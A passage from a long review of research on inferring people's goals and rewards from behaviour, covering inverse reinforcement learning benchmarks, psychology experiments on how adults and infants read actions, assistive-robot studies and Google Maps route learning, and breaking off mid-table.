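The exact calculation earned only 8.7% when the demonstrator's sole flaw was noise, but 92.1% when the demonstrator was both noisy and underconfident. A near-perfect planner divides its choices only between actions of almost equal value. An observer who assumes the demonstrator plans this way probably has to explain noisy choices by inferring nearly equal rewards, which give a machine little basis for choosing between outcomes.

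Across all twelve demonstrators, the learned planner beat the exact one by 17.6 points. An exact planner with the right amount of noise might have beaten both, but the observer would need to know how noisy the demonstrator was. The pessimistic conclusion therefore applies mainly to an observer who already has a good idea of the person's errors. Without that knowledge, learning the planner worked better, even with an inaccurate network.

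### The same grids without a planner

Schwarzer and colleagues later reran this benchmark with supervised reward inference, which learns to predict rewards directly from behaviour. They used an image-processing network that takes a map of the demonstrator's action probabilities and returns a map of rewards. They trained it on 5,000 policies with known rewards, used another 2,000 to choose the best version, and again tested on 1,000. They repeated the whole experiment 30 times.

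Direct inference came close to the maximum for all twelve demonstrators and always matched or beat the planner learned from known rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues conjecture that the older method loses accuracy because it first learns an approximate planner and then inverts it, whereas theirs uses the same labels to learn the inverse directly.

The rerun doesn't isolate this cause, because it changes both the kind of network and the direction of inference. An image network also suits this task unusually well. The observer sees what the demonstrator would do in every cell, so the choices look like a grid of arrows, most of which lead to the cell the demonstrator wants to reach. Finding that cell is close to ordinary image recognition. A better planner network might have narrowed the gap.

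Still, the result removes much of the reason for pessimism when known rewards are available. Shah and colleagues lost the 11 points because they used a planner network, which an observer with thousands of labelled examples doesn't need. The rerun doesn't help an observer without labels.

### Five ways for a robot arm to behave

In the grids, the observer received the demonstrator's complete policy. Schwarzer and colleagues' main experiments were harder because the observer saw only recorded movements of a simulated robot arm. They used two kinds of task from Meta-World, a collection of such simulations. In reaching tasks, the arm had to move its gripper to a target point in space, and in pick-and-place tasks it had to pick up an object and carry it to one. The target point was different in every task.

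Simple programs produced five kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | What the arm does | Demonstrations of each new task |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Heads for the goal, but at each step may move towards a random place instead | 100 |
| "Psychic" | Goes straight to a point displaced from the goal in a fixed way, such as its mirror image | 1 |
| Hard | Draws a circle around the mirror image of the goal | 10 |
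| Gesture | Reaches towards the place where the object should go, without picking it up | 100 |
| Noisy gesture | The same, with random steps | 100 |

In the hard behaviour, the arm can't always reach the far side of the circle, so averaging its positions doesn't give the centre, and the observer has to learn both the mirroring and the distortion.

The observer normally trained on 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with the simulator's own reward, for a total of 12.8 million labels. The labelled states came from separate runs in which the arm reached for random places and, in the pick-and-place task, sometimes carried the object to random positions. The observer then inferred the reward for a new task from demonstrations of it. A reinforcement learning program trained with that inferred reward for 5 million steps in the reaching task or 10 million in pick-and-place.

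Schwarzer and colleagues scored each episode by the fraction of the initial distance to the goal that had been covered, averaged over all 500 steps. The distance is measured from the gripper in the reaching task and from the object in pick-and-place. A score of 0 means no progress on average, and a negative score means that the gripper or object was on average further from the goal than at the start. Even a perfect policy scores below 1, because reaching the goal takes time. An arm that moves steadily to the goal in 50 steps and stays there scores 0.95.

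### Learning from gestures

For the gestures, the three supervised methods and their comparisons had these scores on pick-and-place, with standard errors over 30 trials:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Reward inference | 0.822 ± 0.051 |
| Goal inference | 0.790 ± 0.002 |
| Action inference | 0.791 ± 0.003 |
| Three imitation methods | about 0 |
| Reinforcement learning with the true reward | 0.903 ± 0.011 |

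None of the gestures moved the object, yet all three supervised methods learned enough from them to put it in roughly the right place.

Reward inference has the highest score of the three, but its lead is smaller than its standard error. Its results also varied much more between trials. This is roughly what one would expect if the robot did as well as it does with the true reward in 27 trials and never moved the object in the other three, though other patterns would also fit.

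The other two scores hardly varied, and speed may have limited them. Both methods relied on a scripted controller, a hand-written program that picks up an object and carries it to a given point. Schwarzer and colleagues had slowed this controller down because it kept dropping the object. A run in which the object stays put for 50 steps and then moves at a steady pace to the goal over the next 100 scores 0.80, even though the robot has completed the task. A policy trained with an inferred reward can learn a faster way, so reward inference might have scored slightly higher because of better movement rather than better inference.

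The reaching experiments tested random noise and systematic error separately. Reward inference worked well when the arm had an 87% chance at each step of heading somewhere random, even when the observer saw only one such demonstration. It worked considerably better, and close to the best possible, when the arm reliably went to the wrong place, as long as the right place could be identified from the wrong one.

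### What happens with fewer labels

Nobody is likely to collect 12.8 million labels from a person, so Schwarzer and colleagues also trained the methods on less data. The table gives scores for the hard behaviour. Goal inference uses one label per task, so its score doesn't depend on the number of labelled states.

| Task | Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Reward inference | Action inference | Goal inference |
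|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.930 | 0.958 | 0.972 |
| Reaching | 80 | 10,000 | 0.812 | 0.807 | 0.927 |
| Reaching | 80 | 100 | 0.495 | 0.859 | 0.927 |
| Pick-and-place | 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.784 | 0.795 | 0.765 |
| Pick-and-place | 80 | 10,000 | 0.502 | 0.744 | 0.764 |
| Pick-and-place | 80 | 100 | 0.018 | 0.702 | 0.764 |

With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task, reward inference fell to 0.495 on reaching and almost completely failed on pick-and-place. Goal inference used only 80 labels in total.

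Schwarzer and colleagues attribute the difference to how the inference is used. An error in an inferred goal makes the arm stop a little way from the right point, and an error in an inferred action makes one movement slightly wrong. But a program that optimises an inferred reward searches for the highest value it can find, and that value may be high only because of an error.

Suppose there are 1,000 places, and the true reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. The observer's estimate for each place has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the machine goes to the place with the highest estimate. It then goes to the wrong place about 5% of the time. If the standard deviation rises only a little, to 0.3, it goes to the wrong place nearly half the time. A real network's errors aren't independent, because it gives similar estimates to neighbouring places, but the machine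 is still more likely to choose places whose reward the network overestimates.

The results for reaching fit this explanation. With 80 tasks, increasing the labelled states from 100 to 10,000 raised reward inference from 0.495 to 0.812, about level with action inference. More labelled states leave fewer places where the reward estimate can be badly wrong. Action inference didn't benefit from the extra labels, presumably because it involves no search that would find its errors.

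Pick-and-place was harder because the reward jumps sharply at success, while the rewards for approaching and grasping the object are much smaller. The network couldn't fit all of these accurately. It fit the jump at the expense of the smaller rewards because the jump contributes most to squared error, and the trained robots often failed to grasp the object. Schwarzer and colleagues partly corrected this by gradually training the network on more states in which the arm was handling an object.

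Imitation methods can reduce such problems by keeping the learned policy close to the demonstrations, but that makes no sense when the demonstration is a circle around the wrong point. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest keeping the robot close to states that have labels, or collecting new labels in the states it visits during training. Collecting new labels resembles DAgger, except that the person is asked about rewards instead of actions, and it would also need someone to stay available to answer.

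### What the comparisons measure

The supervised methods scored about 0.8 and the imitation methods scored zero, but they were solving different problems. The imitation methods (behavioural cloning, GAIL and adversarial IRL) were given only demonstrations of the new task. Without the 1,280 labelled tasks, they could not learn that a gesture towards a place stood for moving the object there.

A perfect copy of a gesture would also score zero, because a gesture leaves the object where it was. A perfect copy of the hard behaviour would circle the mirror image of the goal. The three imitation methods scored between −0.93 and −1.81 on that reaching task. Schwarzer and colleagues say they included these methods to illustrate the failure that comes from assuming demonstrations are competent. The experiments do illustrate this, but they don't show that supervised inference makes better use of the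 same information.

A fairer baseline would have fitted a behaviour model to the labelled tasks and then inverted it to infer intent. For gestures, even a crude model in which the arm moves towards the goal might have done well. Shah and colleagues' method would be the natural choice, but it has only worked in small grids, so the robot experiments include no such comparison. The grid benchmark does include one, so it is better evidence that direct inference is an improvement, although its task is easier.

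Schwarzer and colleagues also treated the methods differently in smaller ways. They tuned their own method through extensive experimentation but mostly took the settings for the imitation methods from earlier papers. They also gave the reward network some information about starting positions that they withheld from the imitation methods, because GAIL and adversarial IRL would have used it to tell real demonstrations from copies. These differences probably matter little for the gestures, since better tuning would only have made the imitation methods copy the demonstrations more closely.

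The comparison among the three supervised methods is also uneven. Scripted controllers provided the correct actions for training action inference and turned each inferred goal into movements. The robot therefore didn't have to learn how to pick anything up when it used goal inference. With reward inference, it had to learn this by practice, using a reward that might contain errors. The 80 labels that sufficed for goal inference were useful only because somebody had already written a program for reaching any goal. Otherwise, an engineer would have to build or train one, which would be most of the work for many household tasks.

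The results for goals and actions also appear only in the paper's supplementary material, which reviewers didn't necessarily check. They are still good evidence that the approach works with different kinds of label, but weaker evidence about which kind to choose, because the scores don't account for the resources that the labels and controllers require.

### Learning one policy for each goal

GRAIL, by Elhadad and colleagues, also learns from labelled behaviour, but it models how people behave instead of predicting the goal directly. For each goal on a list, it trains an imitation policy on demonstrations by someone pursuing that goal. Given part of a new trajectory, it compares the observed actions with those that each policy would have taken, and picks the goal whose policy has the smallest average squared error. This step is fast because it requires no planning.

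Their example is a person who leaves home for either a shop to the north-east or a workplace to the south-east. Two routes to the shop are equally short, but the person always takes the one that starts north, through a park. If the person walks east, an observer who assumes only efficiency can't tell which destination they want. An observer who has seen the earlier walks will infer that they are going to work.

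Elhadad and colleagues reproduced this in a nine-by-nine grid, then added other kinds of demonstrator. "Suboptimal" demonstrators in the grid made unnecessary turns on the spot but otherwise followed a shortest path. The table compares three versions of GRAIL with GRAQL, an earlier method that uses reinforcement learning to work out how to reach each goal efficiently. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 if every answer is right.

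| Demonstrator | Goals | Share of path seen | GRAQL | GRAIL (cloning) | GRAIL (GAIL) | GRAIL (adversarial IRL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 2 | 20–40% | 0.3–0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Suboptimal | 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Suboptimal | 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Suboptimal | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Optimal | 2 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
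| Optimal | 6 | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Optimal | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

GRAIL gained most with biased demonstrators. That test was easy for it, because the simulated person always took the same route to each goal, and its training data included seven recordings of that route. GRAQL had no recordings and could do no better than chance.

With suboptimal demonstrators, the gains were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3 when there were several goals. These estimates are very uncertain because each averages ten runs with only three test trajectories per goal. With six goals and 30% of the path, for example, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 0.76 for GRAQL and from 0.71 to 0.96 for GRAIL with cloning. With optimal demonstrators, the cloning version did worse than GRAQL in all nine conditions that Elhadad and colleagues tested, so if people act efficiently, knowing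 that they do helps more than seven examples of their behaviour.

Another experiment used a simulated robot arm with four possible targets, and the observer saw only 2% of each movement. When the arm's movements were noisy, GRAIL's F1 score was up to about 0.4 higher than that of DRACO, another method based on reinforcement learning. GRAIL had 150 training demonstrations per target in this experiment.

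As in the experiments with gestures, only the best-performing method had labelled examples of the demonstrator's behaviour. GRAIL's results therefore mainly show how much such examples help when behaviour departs from the efficient path. The other methods had different advantages, including the true reward for each goal and unlimited practice in the environment.

GRAIL could in principle learn from gestures too. If people who want the cup point at it, the policy for "cup" will learn to point, and the observer will recognise that the next person who points at the cup wants it. But GRAIL needs demonstrations for every goal on the list, and Elhadad and colleagues used at most six goals. Schwarzer and colleagues' goal-inference method predicts coordinates, so it can predict a location that was never a goal in training.

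GRAIL keeps its model of behaviour separate from the prior over goals, which is an advantage over direct goal inference if the mix of goals changes. But its scores aren't calibrated probabilities, so combining them with a new prior would take further work.

### Prediction, recovery and what scripts leave out

Knowing the true reward lets a researcher check something that behaviour can't reveal. Shah and colleagues also measured how well their methods predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same. For the optimal demonstrator, the results were as follows:

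| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and rewards together, without the near-perfect start | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Exact near-perfect planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The ranking of the methods by prediction is the reverse of their ranking by reward. A cell often has several equally good actions, which lowers all the prediction scores. But an observer with only behaviour to go on would have chosen the first method, and a machine using that method's rewards would have earned almost nothing. These results are a numerical example of Christiano's objection to judging a model of a person by its predictions.

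The experiments can't show how often real people resemble any of these demonstrators. Researchers chose the biases, and each simulated demonstrator had one bias, sometimes with added noise, which stayed the same in every task. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that a demonstrator plans the same way in every task, because people have different habits and rules of thumb for different tasks. Schwarzer and colleagues point out that real behaviour combines many kinds of error, but in their tests one short program generated both the training and the test gestures.

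This makes the number of training tasks hard to interpret. Eighty tasks were enough for goal inference to learn what it meant when one program circled the wrong point. But people start from different positions, point with different precision and sometimes change their minds halfway. An observer trained on some people and used with others would have to learn what their gestures have in common, and the number of examples needed depends on how much people differ.

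## Experiments with people

Psychologists have studied which assumptions about behaviour suit real people by asking adults to guess where a moving figure is going and by watching what infants copy. Engineers have tested such assumptions more directly, by building machines that infer what a user wants and measuring whether the user does better with the machine's help.

### How adults read a path

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze. They told the participants that the dot was an alien heading for one of three goals, marked A, B and C. A wall stood in the alien's way, and in some mazes it had a gap. Each of the 99 animations stopped before the alien arrived, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

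Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with the output of four models. All four use inverse planning with Boltzmann noise but differ in their assumptions about goals. In a second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched an alien make up to four complete journeys, then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average answers. Baker and colleagues used cross-validation so that a model with more parameters would not gain an advantage by overfitting.

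| Assumption about the goal | Goal now | Goal earlier | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never changes | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| It can change after any step | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It can include one stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Only the latest step matters | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, a model that looked only at the alien's latest step did almost as well as the best one, because all four models gave similar answers for most of the animations. Their answers differed more in the mazes with a gap in the wall. Suppose the alien walks round the end of the wall although the gap is open, and its next steps lead equally towards A and B. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, since an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. The latest-step model rated A and B about equally. If the alien then turned towards B, people quickly changed their minds,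 whereas the model with a fixed goal still favoured A.

In the third experiment, people expected an alien to make a detour again if it had repeatedly gone out of its way to pass through the same square, but not if a wall explained the route. The model in which the alien had a stop to make on the way matched both of these judgements, as well as how quickly people became more confident. However, the participants only predicted routes, and someone who thought the alien had a habit, with no idea what it was for, might have predicted the same detours. We therefore can't tell from their answers whether they were thinking about goals.

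These results favour enactment as an account of how people read movement. The participants took into account routes the alien could have taken but didn't, which are relevant only if the alien is trying to get somewhere efficiently. However, the instructions said that the aliens were heading for the marked goals. The participants also never learned an alien's true goal, so they couldn't have discovered that an odd movement was a reliable sign of a particular goal.

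People also assumed different levels of rationality in the two experiments. The best fit had $\beta = 2$ in the first and $\beta = 0.5$ in the second. If one of two actions is better by 2, an agent chooses it with probability 0.98 when $\beta = 2$ and 0.73 when $\beta = 0.5$. Baker and colleagues suggest that the second task was harder, and that people may have expected more noise because the instructions said scientists weren't sure how the aliens chose where to go. An observer with a fixed $\beta$ can't adjust to such differences between tasks.

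### Guessing what someone is reaching for

Even the latest-step model involves planning, because it infers which goal would make that step sensible. *Modeling human intention inference in continuous 3D domains by inverse planning* (Qian, Kryven and colleagues, 2021) compared planning with simpler rules. The researchers filmed two actors picking up one of 18 objects from a table, and blurred the actors' faces so viewers couldn't follow their gaze. In the first experiment, 80 people watched either the videos or animated stick figures made from them. Each clip stopped after 20% to 80% of the movement, and the viewer clicked on the object they thought the actor wanted.

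The planning model simulates the actor's body, including its joints and balance, and computes low-effort movements towards each object. Three simpler rules use only the position of the wrist. The first favours objects near the wrist, the second favours objects near a straight line that continues the wrist's path, and the third favours objects near a curve that continues it.

The body simulation predicted people's guesses slightly better than the simple rules did when the actor was standing and the movement had just begun. The rules' predictions improved as the hand approached the object. Qian and colleagues conclude that people simulate the body when they need to and use methods that take less computation when these are good enough. The simulation's advantage was small and limited to some conditions, so this is only modest support for planning.

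The actors in this experiment had been told which object to pick up, so it could also measure whether viewers were right. When the actor was standing, viewers were nearly always right after 80% of the movement. When the actor had to get past a transparent barrier, viewers almost never identified one of the harder objects, and an observer that matched human judgements perfectly would make the same mistakes.

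### Infants who complete a failed act

Adults have had years to learn how people behave, so psychologists have also studied infants. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested 40 children aged 18 months in four groups of ten. One group watched an adult perform five simple acts, such as pulling apart a toy dumbbell and dropping a string of beads into a cylinder. Another group saw only failed attempts. For instance, the adult's hand slipped off the dumbbell three times, and he showed no disappointment. The other two groups saw neither the acts nor the attempts. Each child then had 20 seconds with each object.

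Children who had seen the adult only fail at the acts completed them as often as children who had seen the adult succeed. A child who copied the adult's movements would have let a hand slip off the dumbbell. Meltzoff concluded that the children were re-enacting what the adult had meant to do. He also built a device with pincers that pulled at the dumbbell and slipped off in the same way. Children who watched it pulled the dumbbell apart less often than those who watched a person.

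Bellagamba and Tomasello repeated the experiment in 1999 and found the same result at 18 months, but 12-month-olds seldom completed the acts after seeing failed attempts. In *Do as I do*, Hamlin, Hallinan and Woodward report that 7-month-olds given a simpler task reproduced an adult's goal whether or not the adult completed the action, provided that the action was clearly directed at the goal.

Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002) offer a rival explanation in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*. They point out that failed attempts also provide information about the objects. When Meltzoff's adult failed to put the beads in the cylinder, the beads crossed its rim, whereas they fell beside it in the comparison group that saw him handle the objects without attempting the act. An infant who saw the beads cross the rim could learn that they go in the cylinder without thinking about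 what the adult wanted.

Huang, Heyes and Charman tested this with infants of about 19 months. Some saw the objects before and after the act, but a screen hid the act itself. Others saw the relevant parts of the objects close together, but no attempt at the act. Over the full 20 seconds, both groups completed as many acts as infants who had seen a failed attempt or a full demonstration. When the researchers counted only each infant's first action, those who had seen the full demonstration completed the most acts.

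The failed-attempt results therefore rule out simple copying of movements, but they don't establish that infants infer intentions. The beads beside the cylinder may have shown the infants what to do, or the infants may just have found out what the objects were for. The pincers count somewhat against an explanation based on objects alone, because the dumbbell moved in a similar way whether a person or the pincers held it. But the strange machine might also have distracted the infants from the toy.

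### Why infants copy an odd action

Infants sometimes copy an action even when they have an easier way to get the same result. In a study by Meltzoff, 14-month-olds watched an adult lean forward and switch on a light box with her forehead, and a week later two-thirds of them did the same. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) suspected that the infants thought using the head might have some advantage, since the adult's hands were free and she didn't use them.

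In a test of this explanation, the adult pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. Only 21% of the infants who saw this used their heads, compared with 69% of those who saw her with her hands free. On this explanation, the blanket accounts for why she used her head, so an infant whose own hands are free has no reason to copy her. This is a sophisticated form of enactment, in which the observer uses the person's constraints to decide which parts of the behaviour to copy.

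These percentages represent three of 14 infants in one group and nine of 13 in the other. If three infants in each group had behaved differently, the gap would almost have disappeared. All the infants in both groups also touched the box with their hands, so copying the head action didn't replace the easier method. A later experiment, in which a barrier forced the adult to use the unusual action, found the same pattern in 12-month-olds.

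Another repetition of the lamp experiment gave a different result. The researchers thought the blanket might be distracting, so they gave infants five minutes to get used to it before the demonstration. The Max-Planck-Gesellschaft, a German research organisation, reported that about 70% of the infants then copied the head action even though the adult's hands were occupied. If infants were reasoning about the blanket, more time to look at it should, if anything, have made them copy less. Moritz Daum, who led the research group, concluded that rational thinking is not the reason infants of this age imitate selectively.

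*Rationality or Resonance?* (Sperotto, 2012) describes another alternative, which Paulus and colleagues proposed in 2011. According to their "motor resonance" account, seeing an action activates plans for movements that the infant can already make. An infant who leans forward probably needs hands for support, so the movement of an adult wrapped in a blanket may match the infant's plans less well. This explanation requires no reasoning about goals and is closer to copying.

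The blanket result seriously weakens the case for rational imitation, since a five-minute change to the procedure removed the effect. The barrier experiment had no blanket, although a barrier might also distract an infant. For machine designers, these results show that selective copying doesn't prove the observer has inferred a goal, because differences in attention, or in which movements are easy to reproduce, can produce the same pattern.

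### Showing a task instead of doing it

Unlike these experiments, which all studied how observers interpret behaviour, *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) studied the people who produce it. The researchers asked some participants to do a task on a grid and others to show it to someone who would learn from watching. Those showing the task changed their routes systematically, as a Bayesian model of teaching predicted.

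The best route to a goal can change when somebody is watching. Suppose that red, blue and green tiles may each be safe or dangerous, which gives eight possible rules, and that white tiles are always safe. Someone who knows the rule can reach the goal over white tiles alone. If that is also the shortest route, an observer who sees them take it learns nothing about the colours. If they detour over a red tile and a blue one, the observer can conclude that both colours are safe, which leaves only two of the eight rules. The detour adds a few steps, so it is worth making only if somebody is watching.

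This is evidence for indication, because people chose their behaviour partly for what it would tell the observer. But they were still doing the task, and Ho and colleagues found that even standard IRL learned more from people who were showing the task than from people who were only doing it. An observer can therefore benefit from teaching without assuming that it is being taught, which fits Milli and Dragan's result that a literal robot performed well with real teachers. These demonstrations are a much milder case of indication than a gesture that doesn't attempt the task.

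### Helping someone who misjudges the controls

If enactment is a good model of how people act, a machine that uses it should be able to help them. Reddy and colleagues tested this with a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags, using a main engine and two side thrusters. Most beginners crash, apparently because they underestimate gravity. Their actions would make more sense in a slower game.

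The system first estimates how the player thinks the game's physics works. It considers 100 random settings of the game's seven physical parameters and looks for the mixture of these settings under which the player's past actions would have been close to optimal. The game had nine landing sites because this method requires more than one known task. If the player had only ever tried to land in one place, a belief that every button leads there would explain anything they did.

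The system then corrects each action. If the player presses $a^h$ in state $s$, it carries out

$$a = \arg\min_{a'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(T_{\text{belief}}(\cdot \mid s, a^h)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s, a')\bigr),$$

where $T$ gives the probability of each next state. In other words, it works out where the player expects to end up and chooses the action that really leads there, or as near as possible. In the rewired corridor, a person who presses "right" expects to move right, so the system issues "left". It doesn't need to know whether the person wants the book.

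After a short practice, twelve people with an average age of 24 played 45 rounds with this help and 45 without it. Reddy and colleagues varied which condition came first to separate the effect of the help from improvement through practice. With help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less. The test statistics, $F(1,11) = 109.58$ for successes and $126.33$ for crashes, imply that the average change in each was at least three times its standard deviation across players.

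Players also rated the game with and without help on a scale from 1 to 7. With help, average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25, and with "I landed between the flags" from 1.92 to 4.00. Agreement with "I didn't crash" rose from 1.17 to only 3.00, so the help didn't make the game easy. Players said they understood the physics better with help, although the physics hadn't changed.

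These effects are large for a small study, but the study compared the assistance only with no assistance. The assisted spacecraft moved 30% more slowly on average, and a slower spacecraft is probably easier to land whatever the player believes. A condition that slowed the spacecraft without using the inferred beliefs would have shown how much the inference contributed.

The experiment also didn't test whether the system could adapt to individuals. It used data from earlier players to help each new one, then checked that the new player's own data led to the same estimate. Using earlier players' data works if everybody underestimates gravity, but people with different false beliefs would need separate estimates. Reddy and colleagues also assume that these beliefs stay fixed, which is less plausible for someone who is learning to play.

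### Helping before the goal is clear

The landing system inferred only the next state that the player wanted. A robot that helps someone reach for an object has to consider the goal of the whole movement, and often has to start before that goal is clear. A common approach, called predict-then-blend, predicts the most likely goal and mixes the robot's movement towards it with the user's command. If the robot's confidence in every goal is low, it gives little or no help.

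Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, instead choose the movement with the lowest expected cost over all the possible goals. Suppose someone in a powered wheelchair is in cell 3 of the corridor. The observer gives the cup in cell 0 a probability of 0.4, and the chair in cell 5 and the book in cell 6 a probability of 0.3 each. The table shows how many steps would remain after the wheelchair moves:

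| Move | Cup (0.4) | Chair (0.3) | Book (0.3) | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.9 |
| Right | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |

The cup is the most likely goal, but moving right is better on average because it brings the person closer to both the chair and the book. The robot can help before it knows which of those two the person wants.

To calculate the best plan exactly, the robot would have to consider everything it might later learn about the goal. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the uncertainty will disappear after the present step. This makes the calculation fast, but it also means the robot never moves just to gain information. For example, it wouldn't pause at a fork to see which way the person steers unless pausing was already the best move on average.

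Ten people tested the method by using a joystick to make a robot arm pick up objects. They finished faster and used the joystick less than they did with predict-then-blend. But their opinions of the method were mixed, and some disliked losing control of the arm. Speed and effort therefore don't fully measure whether a machine has done what a person wants, since some people also care about doing the task themselves.

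### Planning and imitation in a building game

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2025) trains an assistant to help a person build houses in the game Minecraft. The assistant can't see the person's plan, and there are far too many possible goals to list. The method treats the problem as an assistance game, like cooperative IRL, and adapts AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games by combining a neural network with a search over future moves. In AssistanceZero, the network also predicts what the person will do and what reward each change to the building will bring, and the search uses these predictions to choose helpful actions.

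Laidlaw and colleagues compared this with imitation, in which the assistant learns to act as a human would. The planning assistant did better in simulation. In a study with human players, it also significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building.

Uncertainty about the goal explains why a copy of a good builder can be a poor assistant. Suppose placing the right block saves the person one action, and placing a wrong one means they need an extra action to remove it. If the assistant's best guess has a probability of 0.4, placing the block adds $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ actions to the person's work on average, so waiting is better. Human builders know their own plans, so they rarely have a reason to wait. An assistant that imitates them will tend to place the block, while one that plans can wait until its best guess is more likely to be right than wrong.

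Planning did better in this comparison, but under particular conditions. The assistant had a precise simulation of the game, in which placing a block always has the same effect. It also relied on a model of how people build and a range of houses to train on. An assistant helping someone fix a kitchen would have none of these, and undoing a mistake there would often take more than one action.

### Helping without inferring a reward

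A machine might also help without working out what the person wants. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train an assistant to increase the influence that a person's actions have on what happens next. Researchers call this influence empowerment, and they measure it by the mutual information between the person's actions $A$ and the future state $S'$:

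$$I(A; S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, or uncertainty. The difference is large if many outcomes are possible and the person's actions determine which one occurs. If each action always has the same effect, the largest possible difference is $\log_2 n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of different outcomes the person can reach.

In the house with a hall, a kitchen and a study, the person in the hall can go left, go right or wait. If both doors are locked, they stay in the hall whatever they do, so their empowerment is zero. Unlocking one door raises it to 1 bit, and unlocking both raises it to about 1.58 bits. An assistant with the keys would therefore unlock both doors, without any theory of why the person might want to go through them.

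Helping a person by increasing their empowerment has an advantage over the methods described so far. The assistant never tries to recover a reward, so Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem doesn't affect it, and it can't become confident about the wrong goal. Myers and colleagues show how to estimate empowerment in settings with too many states to list. Their method did better than earlier ones on a grid with obstacles and in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

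Those tests used simulated partners, so they are weaker evidence about people than the other trials. A more basic problem is that the measure counts outcomes whether or not anyone wants them. Suppose the assistant can open either the study or a passage to four empty storerooms. If waiting counts as an outcome, opening the study gives the person two outcomes (1 bit) and opening the passage gives five (2.32 bits). The assistant will open the passage even if the person has never shown any interest in storerooms.

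A designer could make the assistant treat all the storerooms as the same outcome, but would have to judge what people care about. More options can also be unwelcome. Someone who is trying to wait for a cake may not want the assistant to put the biscuits within reach. Giving a person more options is most useful when the assistant knows little about their goals and most of the options are worth having. Once it has good evidence that someone wants the book, fetching the book is usually better.

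### What small tasks leave untested

In most of these trials, the researchers gave the participants a goal. Players had to land between the flags, and actors had to pick up a particular object. This made success easy to measure, but it removed the hardest part of the problem, which is deciding whether a player who missed the flags had wanted something else, or whether a choice the player later regretted was a mistake. Christiano's objection that inferring what a person wants depends on a model of human error hardly applies to such trials, because the researchers already knew the goal.

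The machines were also given a great deal of information in advance. A system with a list of three objects can be wrong about which one the user wants, but the experiment gives the user no reason to want a fourth. Outside a laboratory, people change their minds, pursue several aims at once and want things that no designer listed. Baker and colleagues found that adults allow for changing goals and intermediate stops when they infer what someone wants. However, the researchers needed a different model for each, and the mazes were too simple to show how people choose between them.

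Most sessions were also short. Someone who uses an assistive arm every day for a year will learn which movements it misreads and avoid them. This could make inference easier, or make a model trained on beginners steadily less accurate. People who rely on such an arm because of a disability may also move quite differently from healthy volunteers with a joystick.

None of these trials tested supervised intent inference with people. The closest evidence is Ho and colleagues' study of people demonstrating a task. A direct test would collect gestures from one group of people, label each gesture with what the person wanted, and see whether a machine trained on this data could help a second group that gestures differently.

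## Systems in use

Unlike most participants in the experiments, drivers who use Google Maps choose their own destinations and have their own reasons for preferring one road to another. They type in the destination, but the app still has to infer how they weigh travel time against distance, road surface, awkward turns and anything else that makes a route attractive.

### Route recommendation in Google Maps

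In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) learned a reward function for recommending routes from trips that people made with the app's navigation switched on. A state is a road segment, and an action is a turn onto the next segment. Every reward is zero or negative, and the app recommends the route with the highest total reward. The worldwide road network has about 200 million states. They trained on 110 million trips and tested on another 10 million from different dates.

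The main reason to learn a reward here is practical. One table of costs serves every destination, whereas a table that stored a policy would need separate entries for each destination, making it 200 million times as large. Google can also compute the costs in advance and answer each request with a fast search for the lowest-cost path.

Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL would be very slow on this network, because every update requires planning again. Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each. They also simplified the network by merging each segment that has only one exit with the next segment, and splitting junctions that have many exits. In tests, these two changes made training 2.7 times faster with almost no loss of quality.

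Barnes and colleagues also changed the model of driver behaviour. For the first $H$ turns, the driver chooses noisily according to soft values. After that, the driver takes the route with the highest total reward, which a standard shortest-path algorithm finds quickly. With no limit on $H$ this is maximum-entropy IRL, and with $H = 1$ it is Bayesian IRL. Setting $H = 10$ worked best, giving the most accurate routes and training 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL. They suggest that people may consider many routes for the next stretch of road and only approximate the rest.

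One measure of success was how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the driver took. Another was overlap, the number of segments the two routes share divided by the number that appear in either.

| Trips | Costs | Exact match | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, worldwide | Travel time | 38.9% | 65.4% |
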